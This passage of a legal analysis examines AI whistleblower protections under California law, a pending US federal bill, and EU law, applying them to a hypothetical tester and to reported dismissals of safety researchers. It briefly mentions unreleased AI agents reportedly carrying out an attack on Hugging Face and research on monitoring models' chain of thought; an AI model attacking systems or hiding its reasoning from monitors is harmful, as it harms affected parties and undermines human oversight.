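The federal bill has no equivalent of SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions chatbots that encourage users' delusions and so contribute to mental health crises. A safety researcher with evidence that this was happening to a few dozen users would be unlikely to succeed under SB 53's catastrophic-risk ground, but she could have a good claim under the federal bill.

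The words "substantial and specific" still exclude vague fears. They come from the law that protects federal employees, and judges applying that law consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. A warning that some future model might escape human control would probably fail, as Bullock and Arnold also expect. The tester can point to a particular model and fault, and to a launch date one week away. She would struggle to show that harm is likely, because she doesn't yet know why the logs went off.

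The phrase about an appropriate response is a bigger problem. Gitau and colleagues object that no comparable federal law contains it and that a company could cite even a cosmetic response as proof that it responded. They also fear that a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response. That may overstate the problem, since the bill protects a report of conduct that she "reasonably believes" meets the definition. But the phrase could leave someone who reports early unprotected. If the tester tells her manager about the logs an hour after the trials, the company has not yet had time to respond, and its lawyers could argue that she reported no failure.

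A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary did not reach a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. Under the bill, she could sue up to six years after the retaliation or three years after learning the key facts, with an overall limit of ten years.

Under the bill, a whistleblower must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue, and she may have only 90 days to do so, because the bill adopts the complaint procedures of an aviation law with that deadline. Legal 500 describes a six-year period for filing a claim, but a court could reject the case of an employee who relied on that and waited four months to complain. Congress could remove the doubt by writing a deadline for the first complaint into the bill, as it did in Sarbanes-Oxley.

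A worker who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including for her legal costs. At an AI developer, the value of this award depends on whether back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, an engineer who spent a year out of work would receive roughly $480,000 to $620,000 in double back pay. If it also counted the equity, she would receive about $1.1 million.

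The bill also prevents employers from using contracts to waive these rights or to send disputes to private arbitration. An employee could therefore rely on the Act even if she had signed an exit agreement like OpenAI's. However, she would have to know this, and the bill doesn't stop a company from asking her to sign such an agreement.

### AIWI's proposed amendments

In July 2026 AIWI published amendments that Gitau and colleagues had drafted with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a research group. They support the bill as it stands but want Congress to:

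- delete the phrase about an appropriate response, so that the danger alone is enough;
- cover violations of state AI laws and add state regulators and attorneys general as recipients;
- protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, including outside evaluators whom the developer doesn't pay;
- protect people who lawfully help a colleague report, or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal;
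- state that back pay includes equity, and let courts keep an employee in her job while her case continues;
- presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer shows otherwise;
- treat withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation if a report prompted it, and let the worker stay for up to two years at a time while her complaint is pending;
- ban agreements that discourage protected reports, even if the company never enforces them;
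- fine companies up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and make deliberate retaliation a crime; and
- protect disclosure to the public in limited circumstances.

Adding state law may be the most useful change for the tester. As the bill stands, reporting that her company broke a testing promise that California law makes binding would not count as reporting a federal violation. She would have to show that, by skipping the test, the company also failed to respond properly to a specific danger. AIWI's change would let her rely on the broken promise itself.

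The change for visa holders matters because many researchers at these companies need an employer to sponsor their visas. A foreign researcher who loses her job may have to leave the country long before the Labor Department decides her case, and double back pay two years later would not undo that.

The criminal penalties are harder to justify. An individual could face up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the victim had reported a serious public danger. Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions and rely mainly on the deterrent effect. A fine of 1% of revenue could already deter a large company, since it would come to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Prison terms would also give executives a personal reason to oppose a bill that has so far attracted little resistance.

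The proposal on public disclosure would protect an employee who went to the press after other channels had failed to act within a reasonable time. It would also protect her if she reasonably believed that the danger was serious and imminent, or that those channels were useless or likely to lead to retaliation or a cover-up. Gitau and colleagues call direct public disclosure unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees already have some protection for it. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on overnight flights. An AI tester's information may be more valuable to competitors than his was, which is a reason to set conditions like these but not to exclude the press entirely.

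### What opponents could object to

Organised opposition to the federal bill is hard to find. Bullock and Arnold noted in June 2025 that industry had offered no substantial pushback. They added that Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball, both sceptical of AI regulation, had reacted favourably to whistleblower bills such as SB 53. TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed an earlier version of SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 also regulated safety frameworks and incident reports, so TechNet may not have objected to the whistleblower protections.

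The bill deals fairly well with the worry about trade secrets, because it protects only reports to the government or within the company. It also covers only a "lawful act" of providing information, so someone who broke into a colleague's files to get the information might have no protection.

Opponents have a stronger case against the bill's breadth. It applies to nearly every employer that uses AI, although its supporters present it as a law for insiders at frontier AI companies. Its definition of AI includes any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", and an employer is anyone in commerce who pays a worker. The bill excludes common products such as word processors, but it would cover a bank with its own credit-scoring model. It might also cover a warehouse that underpaid staff because of its scheduling software, since this could be a violation of federal law connected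 with the use of AI. Congress may want to protect these workers too, but it could limit the bill to developers of advanced models if smaller employers objected.

### Where Congress stands in December 2026

Grassley's bill has not passed. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50 listed that referral as the last action. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote in support of the bill to Bill Cassidy, the chairman of the health committee.

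In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop by objecting. Legal 500 reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November. It is unclear who objected or why. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. A Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). His bill was separate from Grassley's, so that objection doesn't explain what happened to Grassley's.

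The whistleblower bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the midterm victories that gave Democrats control of both houses. The bill's prospects may improve, since four of its seven Senate sponsors are Democrats and the committee will have a new chair, but Democratic support doesn't guarantee it a place on a crowded agenda.

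The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill to regulate frontier developers, could affect whistleblowers even if it never mentions them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would require companies to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. None of these duties concerns retaliation, but the source is a news summary, and the full bill may address retaliation elsewhere.

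Trahan's office said that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it overrode SB 53's transparency rules, California employees could no longer rely on violations of those rules. The separate whistleblower chapter might survive, depending on the bill's exact wording. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. The bill's new federal duties could also help whistleblowers. If Congress passed Grassley's Act as well, breaking a federal testing rule would count as a violation of federal law under that Act, and the tester would no longer have to argue about dangers and responses.

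A separate bill on federal contractors has gone further. The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act (S. 4631) would protect contractors from retaliation, including when a federal employee orders it. On 30 November the House debated the bill, and the chair announced that it had passed by voice vote. Glenn Grothman, the Wisconsin Republican who had brought it up, then objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the question, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Members often make this objection to force a recorded vote, so it doesn't necessarily signal opposition. The bill could help AI staff whose employers work for the government, but it wouldn't protect staff across the industry.

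### One skipped test under each law

Suppose the tester's company promised in its published safety framework to test whether each model could help with biological weapons. She learns that it launched a model without this test. The table shows whether each law would protect her if she told her manager, the state attorney general or a journalist. The last column assumes that she is a self-employed contractor for the developer. She works in California, except in the row for New York.

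| Law | Employee tells her manager | Employee tells the state attorney general | Employee tells a journalist | Self-employed contractor makes the same reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only at a public company, and if she suspects securities or shareholder fraud | No; the law names federal recipients | No | Unclear; *Lawson* concerned contractors' employees |
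| Dodd-Frank | On the same conditions, and only if she has also told the SEC | No | No | Unclear |
| New York section 740 | Yes | Yes, usually after trying to tell the company | No | Same as for an employee |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | If she reasonably believes the company left a specific danger without a proper response | Probably, on the same condition | No | Same as for an employee |
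| The same bill with AIWI's amendments | Yes | Yes | Only if other routes have failed or would be futile, or the danger is imminent | Same as for an employee |

Whether California law protects the employee depends on where the company made its promise. If the promise appeared only in an internal memo, breaking it would probably not violate SB 53, and section 1102.5 would help her only if she could identify another law the company may have broken. Consumer protection law might apply if the company told customers that it had run the test. She should find this out before she writes her report, because naming the suspected violation there would do her no harm and may decide whether the law protects her.

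Reporting to either the manager or the attorney general is risky for the contractor in California, because the developer can end her contract and she has no clear claim under either state statute. A tester employed by a staffing firm is slightly better off, because Section 1102.5 forbids the firm from punishing her for reporting the violation to the attorney general. But the developer may ask the firm to send someone else, and she would then have to persuade a court that the developer was also her employer.

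## Retaliation and how it is proved

Suppose the tester reports the skipped biological-weapons test to her manager. Three weeks later the company dismisses her, saying her work was careless. If the law protects her report, the company may not dismiss her for making it, but she has to show that it dismissed her for that reason.

Retaliation is a dismissal, demotion, threat or other harm that an employer imposes because of a protected disclosure. An employee who sues over it generally has to prove four things:

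1. She made a disclosure that a statute protects.
2. The employer knew about the disclosure or suspected it.
3. The employer harmed her.
4. The disclosure helped cause the harm.

An anonymous report makes the employer's knowledge harder to prove. If the tester used a hotline and nobody could identify her, the company can say that whoever dismissed her didn't know she had reported anything. California's section 1102.5 helps a little, because it also forbids an employer to punish someone it believes has made a disclosure or may make one. A tester who thinks her manager has guessed may be safer sending him a dated message saying she made the report.

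Dismissal is plainly a harm, but a tester whose company takes her off evaluations or cuts her access to computing power would have to show that the change made her job materially worse. Most disputes are about why the employer acted, which the employee has to infer.

### When the employer had more than one reason

The tester may have made careless mistakes and also angered her manager by reporting. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court decided how section 1102.5 applies when both are true.

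Wallen Lawson handled PPG's paint in Lowe's stores. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that the stores would sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained anonymously to PPG's ethics hotline twice and told the supervisor he would not do it. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. It later dismissed Lawson, saying he had missed his sales targets.

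A federal trial court applied an older test from discrimination law. Under that test, PPG only had to state a legitimate reason for its action, and Lawson then had to prove that the reason was a pretext, which he failed to do. The California Supreme Court, answering a question from the federal appeals court, held that this was the wrong test. Under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, the employee must show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the employer's action against the employee. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons without the report.

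An employee can therefore win even if the employer's stated reason is true. Suppose a jury finds that the tester's report contributed to her dismissal, but also thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her for carelessness anyway. The company would win if it only had to show that this was more likely than not, but it has to show it by "clear and convincing" evidence. Courts don't put a number on that standard, but if it means roughly 75%, the company loses.

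The US Supreme Court took a similar view of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant them. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, despite a recent strong performance review. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that he had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that Murray had to prove that his report contributed to his dismissal, but not that anyone at UBS bore him ill will. The court gave the example of an employer that moves a whistleblower because it thinks he would be happier in a job without reporting duties. A manager who takes the tester off evaluations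 to spare her stress could likewise be retaliating.

In February 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect" the employer's decision in any way. The appeals court ruled that a report must have actually contributed to the decision, not just been the kind of report that might.

SB 53 divides the burden of proof as section 1102.6 does. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would too, because it borrows its procedures from the same aviation law that Sarbanes-Oxley does.

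### How employees show pretext

An employee in California no longer has to prove that the employer's explanation was a pretext, but a false explanation is still some of the best evidence that the employee's report contributed to the employer's decision. Courts infer pretext mainly from timing, documents, changes in the employer's explanation and comparisons with other employees.

A dismissal soon after a report looks suspicious. Since 2024, section 98.6 of California's Labor Code has created a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts. But timing is weaker evidence of retaliation against safety staff whose job is to raise concerns, who are also the most likely to need protection. If an employee makes two reports in a year and the company dismisses her on a random date, there is only about a 16% chance that the date falls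 within 30 days after a report (60 ÷ 365). If she reports every month, the date is almost certain to fall within that window.

Documents can help more. A good performance review from the month before the report would undercut the claim that the tester was careless, while earlier warnings about her mistakes would support it. The company holds most of these records, so she may see them only after she sues and the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. She should write down what she remembers and ask a lawyer before copying anything, because taking confidential files would give the company a new justification for dismissing her.

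Changing its explanation for a dismissal also counts against an employer. If the company tells the tester that it is restructuring her team and later tells the court that she was careless, a jury may believe neither reason. The change can be innocent, though, because managers often give a gentler reason in a dismissal meeting to avoid an argument.

Comparing a whistleblower's treatment with that of colleagues who did the same thing but reported nothing can help show retaliation. If a company says it fired a tester for carelessness, but four other testers made similar mistakes and kept their jobs, carelessness is unlikely to be the reason. Only a few people at an AI developer may do comparable work, so a fair comparison can be hard to find.

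### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Assessing the dismissals of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang requires this kind of evidence, most of which is still private. The Wall Street Journal gave the fullest account, which appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three worked on whether people can monitor an AI model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a human or another program can check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models this way. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI and several of its rivals.

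In summer 2026 staff at AI companies were discussing new designs for models that would reason for longer and write less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

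Korbak, OpenAI's contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing development so that safety work can catch up. She and more than a thousand other people at AI companies signed a July letter calling for it.

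On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

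A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. The table lists the reasons the three say OpenAI gave them, based on their statements to the Journal and their posts on X, which KJZZ and The Indian Express quote.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's reply | What OpenAI has said about it |
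|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are basic security practice | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same as for Korbak |
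| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |

In their letter of 8 October, the fired researchers denied being the source for The Information's article. They wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models and to support open dialogue with outside researchers. They also wanted written rules on how employees may work with safety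 organisations.

OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the recommendations. On 9 October it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once. It did not describe the breach, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

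### Would the three have a claim?

Their talks with METR probably weren't protected disclosures, because neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 covers disclosures to outside safety groups. If OpenAI had authorised the talks, the authorisation would still be a strong answer to the charge of misconduct.

The concerns they raised inside OpenAI are a better basis for a claim. But under SB 53, a proposal that the whole industry avoid certain designs may be too general to count as a warning about OpenAI's own activities. A complaint about a particular model would be more specific, and thezvi describes Korbak as one of the more outspoken people inside OpenAI about how hard Astra was to monitor. The three would still have to connect poor monitoring to harm on the scale SB 53 requires, or identify a law OpenAI was breaking.

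OpenAI clearly knew their views, and dismissal is clearly a harm. The timing supports both sides on the cause of the dismissals. The company dismissed the three within weeks of their campaign over monitoring, but also within weeks of a leak about the same subject. The leak gave OpenAI a reason to investigate people who had discussed Astra's design with outsiders, whatever their opinions. But if investigators looked harder at these three because they had been critical, their criticism may have contributed to their dismissal even though the leak was real.

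OpenAI's statements about Wang are the hardest to reconcile. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her over access to an executive's email, but a spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to what it thinks she did with the email, or to something else, and a court would expect it to specify its reason.

Comparing these three with the other employees OpenAI questioned in the same investigation could help show whether it retaliated. Only the three are publicly known to have lost their jobs over the investigation. If the others had also used disappearing messages with outside researchers but had not campaigned on safety, the three would have strong evidence. The comparison would show little if the others had only answered questions about colleagues.

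If OpenAI has a message in which a researcher gave Greenblatt details of Astra's design without permission, it could probably show that it would have dismissed that researcher anyway. OpenAI can't quote messages that have disappeared, and the researchers can't use them to clear themselves. OpenAI may have other evidence, such as records of who opened which files. It would need evidence against each researcher, since proof that one of them leaked would not justify dismissing the other two.

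None of the three is publicly known to have sued, and no court or agency is known to have made a finding about the dismissals. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on OpenAI's internal culture, but it relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, so a court could decide the case without asking why OpenAI dismissed anyone. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. The case may still reveal internal documents about how the company treated staff who warned it.

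### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its models. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* reports his account that he sent the memo to the board after a major security incident, and that the personnel department gave him a formal warning for doing so.

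OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner over alleged leaks in April 2024 and reportedly dismissed his colleague Pavel Izmailov on the same grounds, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI's main official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was that he had shared a document with outside researchers about six months earlier. He says the document contained nothing sensitive. He also says OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it was dismissing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

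If someone at OpenAI did say that about the memo, a jury would hardly need to infer anything. The memo would be a contributing factor even if he had also broken a rule by sharing the document, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him for sharing the document alone. The six-month delay would make that harder to prove, unless OpenAI had only just found out that he had shared it.

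But he would first have to show that the memo was a protected disclosure. Weak security may not be illegal, and if it isn't, section 1102.5 would not cover a warning about it. SB 53 did not yet exist. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill this gap by covering reports of security lapses.

### Two cases in court

Devin Kim and Robert Gruendel have both sued, so a court may eventually test their evidence. There appear to be no reported rulings on whether either man faced retaliation, and what follows is mostly their allegations.

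Kim joined xAI in 2024 and came to lead its work on tools for post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model behaves. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026 (Berg, 2026, *Former xAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). In the complaint, he says he repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to helping spread weapons of mass destruction (The Spokesman-Review, *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*).

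Kim blames his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, and says Ba ignored Elon Musk's instructions to set up proper safety testing. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* gives more of the allegations:

- Ba said he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one, and Musk had to intervene.
- During the launch of a coding model, Ba tried to avoid an audit that EU rules required by misrepresenting the model's metrics.
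- In September 2025 Kim was about to present his safety findings to company leadership. Ba called him into his office first and told him they should "go [their] separate ways".

xAI and SpaceX did not respond to the outlets' requests for comment.

Kim's case on knowledge and timing looks strong if he can prove his account. He complained directly to Ba, who dismissed him. The planned presentation is stronger evidence than an ordinary gap between complaint and dismissal, because it gives Ba a reason to act that day. Records of Musk's intervention could confirm that the disagreement was real. xAI could answer that Musk, its chief executive, wanted more safety work, so it had no reason to punish someone for demanding it. That would not help much if Ba made the decision, since Kim claims Ba was defying Musk.

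The protected disclosure may be harder to prove. SB 53 took effect months after Kim's dismissal, so he has to rely on older law. Under section 1102.5, a warning that a company will break the law is weaker than a report that it already has. The allegation about the EU audit is more definite, but the section refers to local, state and federal law, so breaking a European rule would not be enough by itself. This may be why the complaint mentions discrimination, which American law forbids.

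Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued in federal court in northern California in November 2025, two months after the company dismissed him. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says he told the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. One had already cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also says he prepared a safety plan for two prospective investors, and that the company "gutted" it the same month it closed a large funding round.

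Gruendel says Figure AI attributed his dismissal to a vague change in business direction. The company now says it dismissed him for poor performance and that it will disprove his allegations in court. If he can prove the company gave him the first explanation, for example with a letter, he will have evidence of shifting reasons, which many employees lack. Figure AI could reply that it gave the vaguer reason to be polite. His performance reviews should help settle this, particularly any written before he began to complain.

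Gruendel can point to two possible violations of the law. A robot malfunctioning near staff might breach workplace safety rules, and showing investors a safety plan and then abandoning it might mislead them. Figure AI can argue that it was free to change an internal plan and that investors in a young company expect such changes. Gruendel only needs to have reasonably believed that the conduct was unlawful, so he could lose the argument about fraud and still have a claim for retaliation.

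### The effect on colleagues

Dismissing one person can silence many others, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now "afraid of raising safety concerns" and of talking to third parties. Wang wrote that staff were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. Two years earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had chilled attempts to publish research on the risks of human-level AI. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

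All of this testimony comes from people in dispute with the company, and Korbak was passing on what others had told him. It may still be true, since frightened employees are unlikely to give interviews. There is also some evidence of how openly staff spoke before Korbak's dismissal. Shortly before OpenAI dismissed him, he posted that he was unhappy with much of what it did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Many staff also signed the July letter on pacing. If OpenAI's employees stop posting such things, that change would be more informative than silence alone.

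OpenAI could measure the effect better than anyone outside the company. As an invented example, suppose its staff made 40 safety reports a month before the dismissals and 28 afterwards, while reports at a rival fell from 40 to 36. If OpenAI's reports would otherwise have fallen by the same 10%, the shortfall is about eight a month. A real fall could also have other causes, such as staff taking their concerns to the new outside assessors instead.

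How a company explains a dismissal probably affects how far the fear spreads. If OpenAI had said that a researcher sent a diagram of Astra's architecture to an outsider, colleagues would know not to do that. Because it mentioned only sensitive information and broken trust, a cautious colleague may avoid all outside researchers, including those she has permission to talk to. Anthropic gave its employees a clearer rule in autumn 2026, when it granted METR staff "employee-like access". It told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, one of which was model architectures.

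### Misconduct by people who raise concerns

Someone who has raised a safety concern may also leak secrets, bully colleagues or do bad work. If no company dared to dismiss such people, an employee who expected to lose her job could protect herself by filing a complaint first. Colleagues she had mistreated would suffer for it, and managers would start to doubt sincere reports.

The law deals with this by letting the employer prove that it would have acted anyway. Suppose the tester's manager had recorded three serious errors before she reported the skipped test, and the company had dismissed two other testers for similar errors. The company would probably win, even if her report had annoyed the manager. The heavy burden of proof mainly hurts employers who kept no records or treated similar cases differently. It is hard on a badly organised company with an honest reason, but a lighter burden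 would hurt employees more, because the company controls nearly all the evidence.

OpenAI's interest in secrecy also deserves some weight. Anthropic didn't let its staff share model architectures with METR either, so it isn't suspicious that OpenAI guards them. If one of the three shared such details without permission, a concern for safety would not oblige OpenAI to keep that person. OpenAI may also have good reasons to say little in public, since a detailed account could harm the researchers' reputations or reveal more about the leak.

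Those reasons don't explain why, as Korbak says, OpenAI put nothing in writing for the people it dismissed. A company can give an employee a dated letter that names the rule and the act without publishing either. It could also have an outside lawyer review the evidence before dismissing anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. The review might take a week, but the company could suspend the employee's access to its systems during that time, so a real leaker would gain very little from the delay.

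## Reporting to a regulator in Europe, and the case for anonymity and rewards

If the tester reports to her manager, she is warning a company that profits from the launch and can dismiss her. A regulator has no financial interest in the launch and can keep her name from her employer. It can also order the company to produce records, so she can tell the regulator which trials to ask for without copying anything herself.

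*Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lets the European Commission demand whatever information it needs to check that the provider of a general-purpose model is complying. Each request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A request for exactly the trials the tester named could identify her as the source, so a careful official would ask for every trial from that month.

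The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a formal request. The dialogue could clear up a misunderstanding quickly, but it would also warn a company that has something to hide.

### What the Whistleblower Directive protects

Suppose the tester works in her company's Dublin office. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), or Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member states had to write into national law by December 2021, so she would enforce her rights in an Irish court. A colleague in San Francisco could send the same report to Brussels, but if the company dismissed him, he would probably have to rely on American law.

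The Directive protects many people whom California's statutes leave out, including self-employed contractors, shareholders, job applicants and anyone who works under a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. A data worker at an outsourcing firm qualifies even though the developer doesn't employ him. The Directive also forbids the kinds of retaliation he is most likely to face, such as ending a contract for services early, failing to renew a temporary contract or blacklisting him across an industry. The developer doesn't have to open its hotline to him, but he can report directly to a public authority.

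A report must concern a breach of EU law in certain fields, such as product safety or data protection, or conduct that defeats the purpose of those rules. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to infringements of that Act. This protection took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Before then, people who reported a breach of the AI Act could count on protection only if the breach also fell within a field the Directive already covered.

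In California, the tester's case depended on what her company had promised in its safety framework. In Europe, the AI Act itself requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains. If one week is too short for a proper evaluation, the launch may breach the Act even if the company never promised four weeks.

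Article 2(8) of the Act, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A company that tests a model badly but never releases it may therefore break no rule. But the Directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", so a tester whose company plans to launch in a week can report the coming release. These rules are much harder to apply to a model that only the company's own staff use, even though unreleased models reportedly carried out the Hugging Face attack. The Act's duties for many high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, don't apply until December 2027, so failing to meet them isn't yet a breach.

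### Deadlines, publicity and proof

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. Member states must encourage people to use it first if the company can deal with the problem and they see no risk of retaliation. They may still go directly to an authority. The table gives the Directive's deadlines for replies and, in the last column, those that Pingen reports for the AI Office's reporting tool.

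| Step | Company | National authority | AI Office tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm receipt | 7 days | 7 days | 7 working days |
| Say whether it can handle the case | No deadline | No fixed deadline; it must pass the report to the right authority within a reasonable time | 14 working days |
| Report on follow-up | 3 months | 3 months, or 6 in justified cases | 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases |

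An office could meet all these deadlines and still reply long after next week's launch. The deadlines also affect when the tester may go public, because the Directive protects her for doing so if she has reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action in the time allowed. If she waited for her company's answer before going to the authority, she could wait more than six months in total, or more than nine with an extension, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Reporting to both at once would cut the wait roughly in half.

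She can go public without waiting if she reasonably believes the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A launch on the company's own website is a weaker case, because the company can withdraw the model. She can also go public immediately if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or has little chance of working, for instance because the company might destroy the evidence.

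A protected reporter isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Disclosing the logs would probably meet that test, but disclosing the model's weights would not. She can't sign these rights away, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's would not remove them. Sending two redacted pages privately to an outside safety group would still be risky, because that is neither a report to a public authority nor a public disclosure.

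If the company dismisses her, she has to prove that she reported and suffered harm. The court must then presume retaliation unless the company proves that it acted on "duly justified grounds". In California she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. If the evidence on that point were evenly balanced, she would lose in California but win in Dublin. The company could still defend itself by proving that nobody involved in the decision knew about her report.

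### The AI Office's reporting tool

The Commission opened a whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025, according to MLex's *New tool for whistleblowing on EU's AI law has launched, Commission says* (2025). It is open to employees, contractors, shareholders, members of management bodies and anyone else with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

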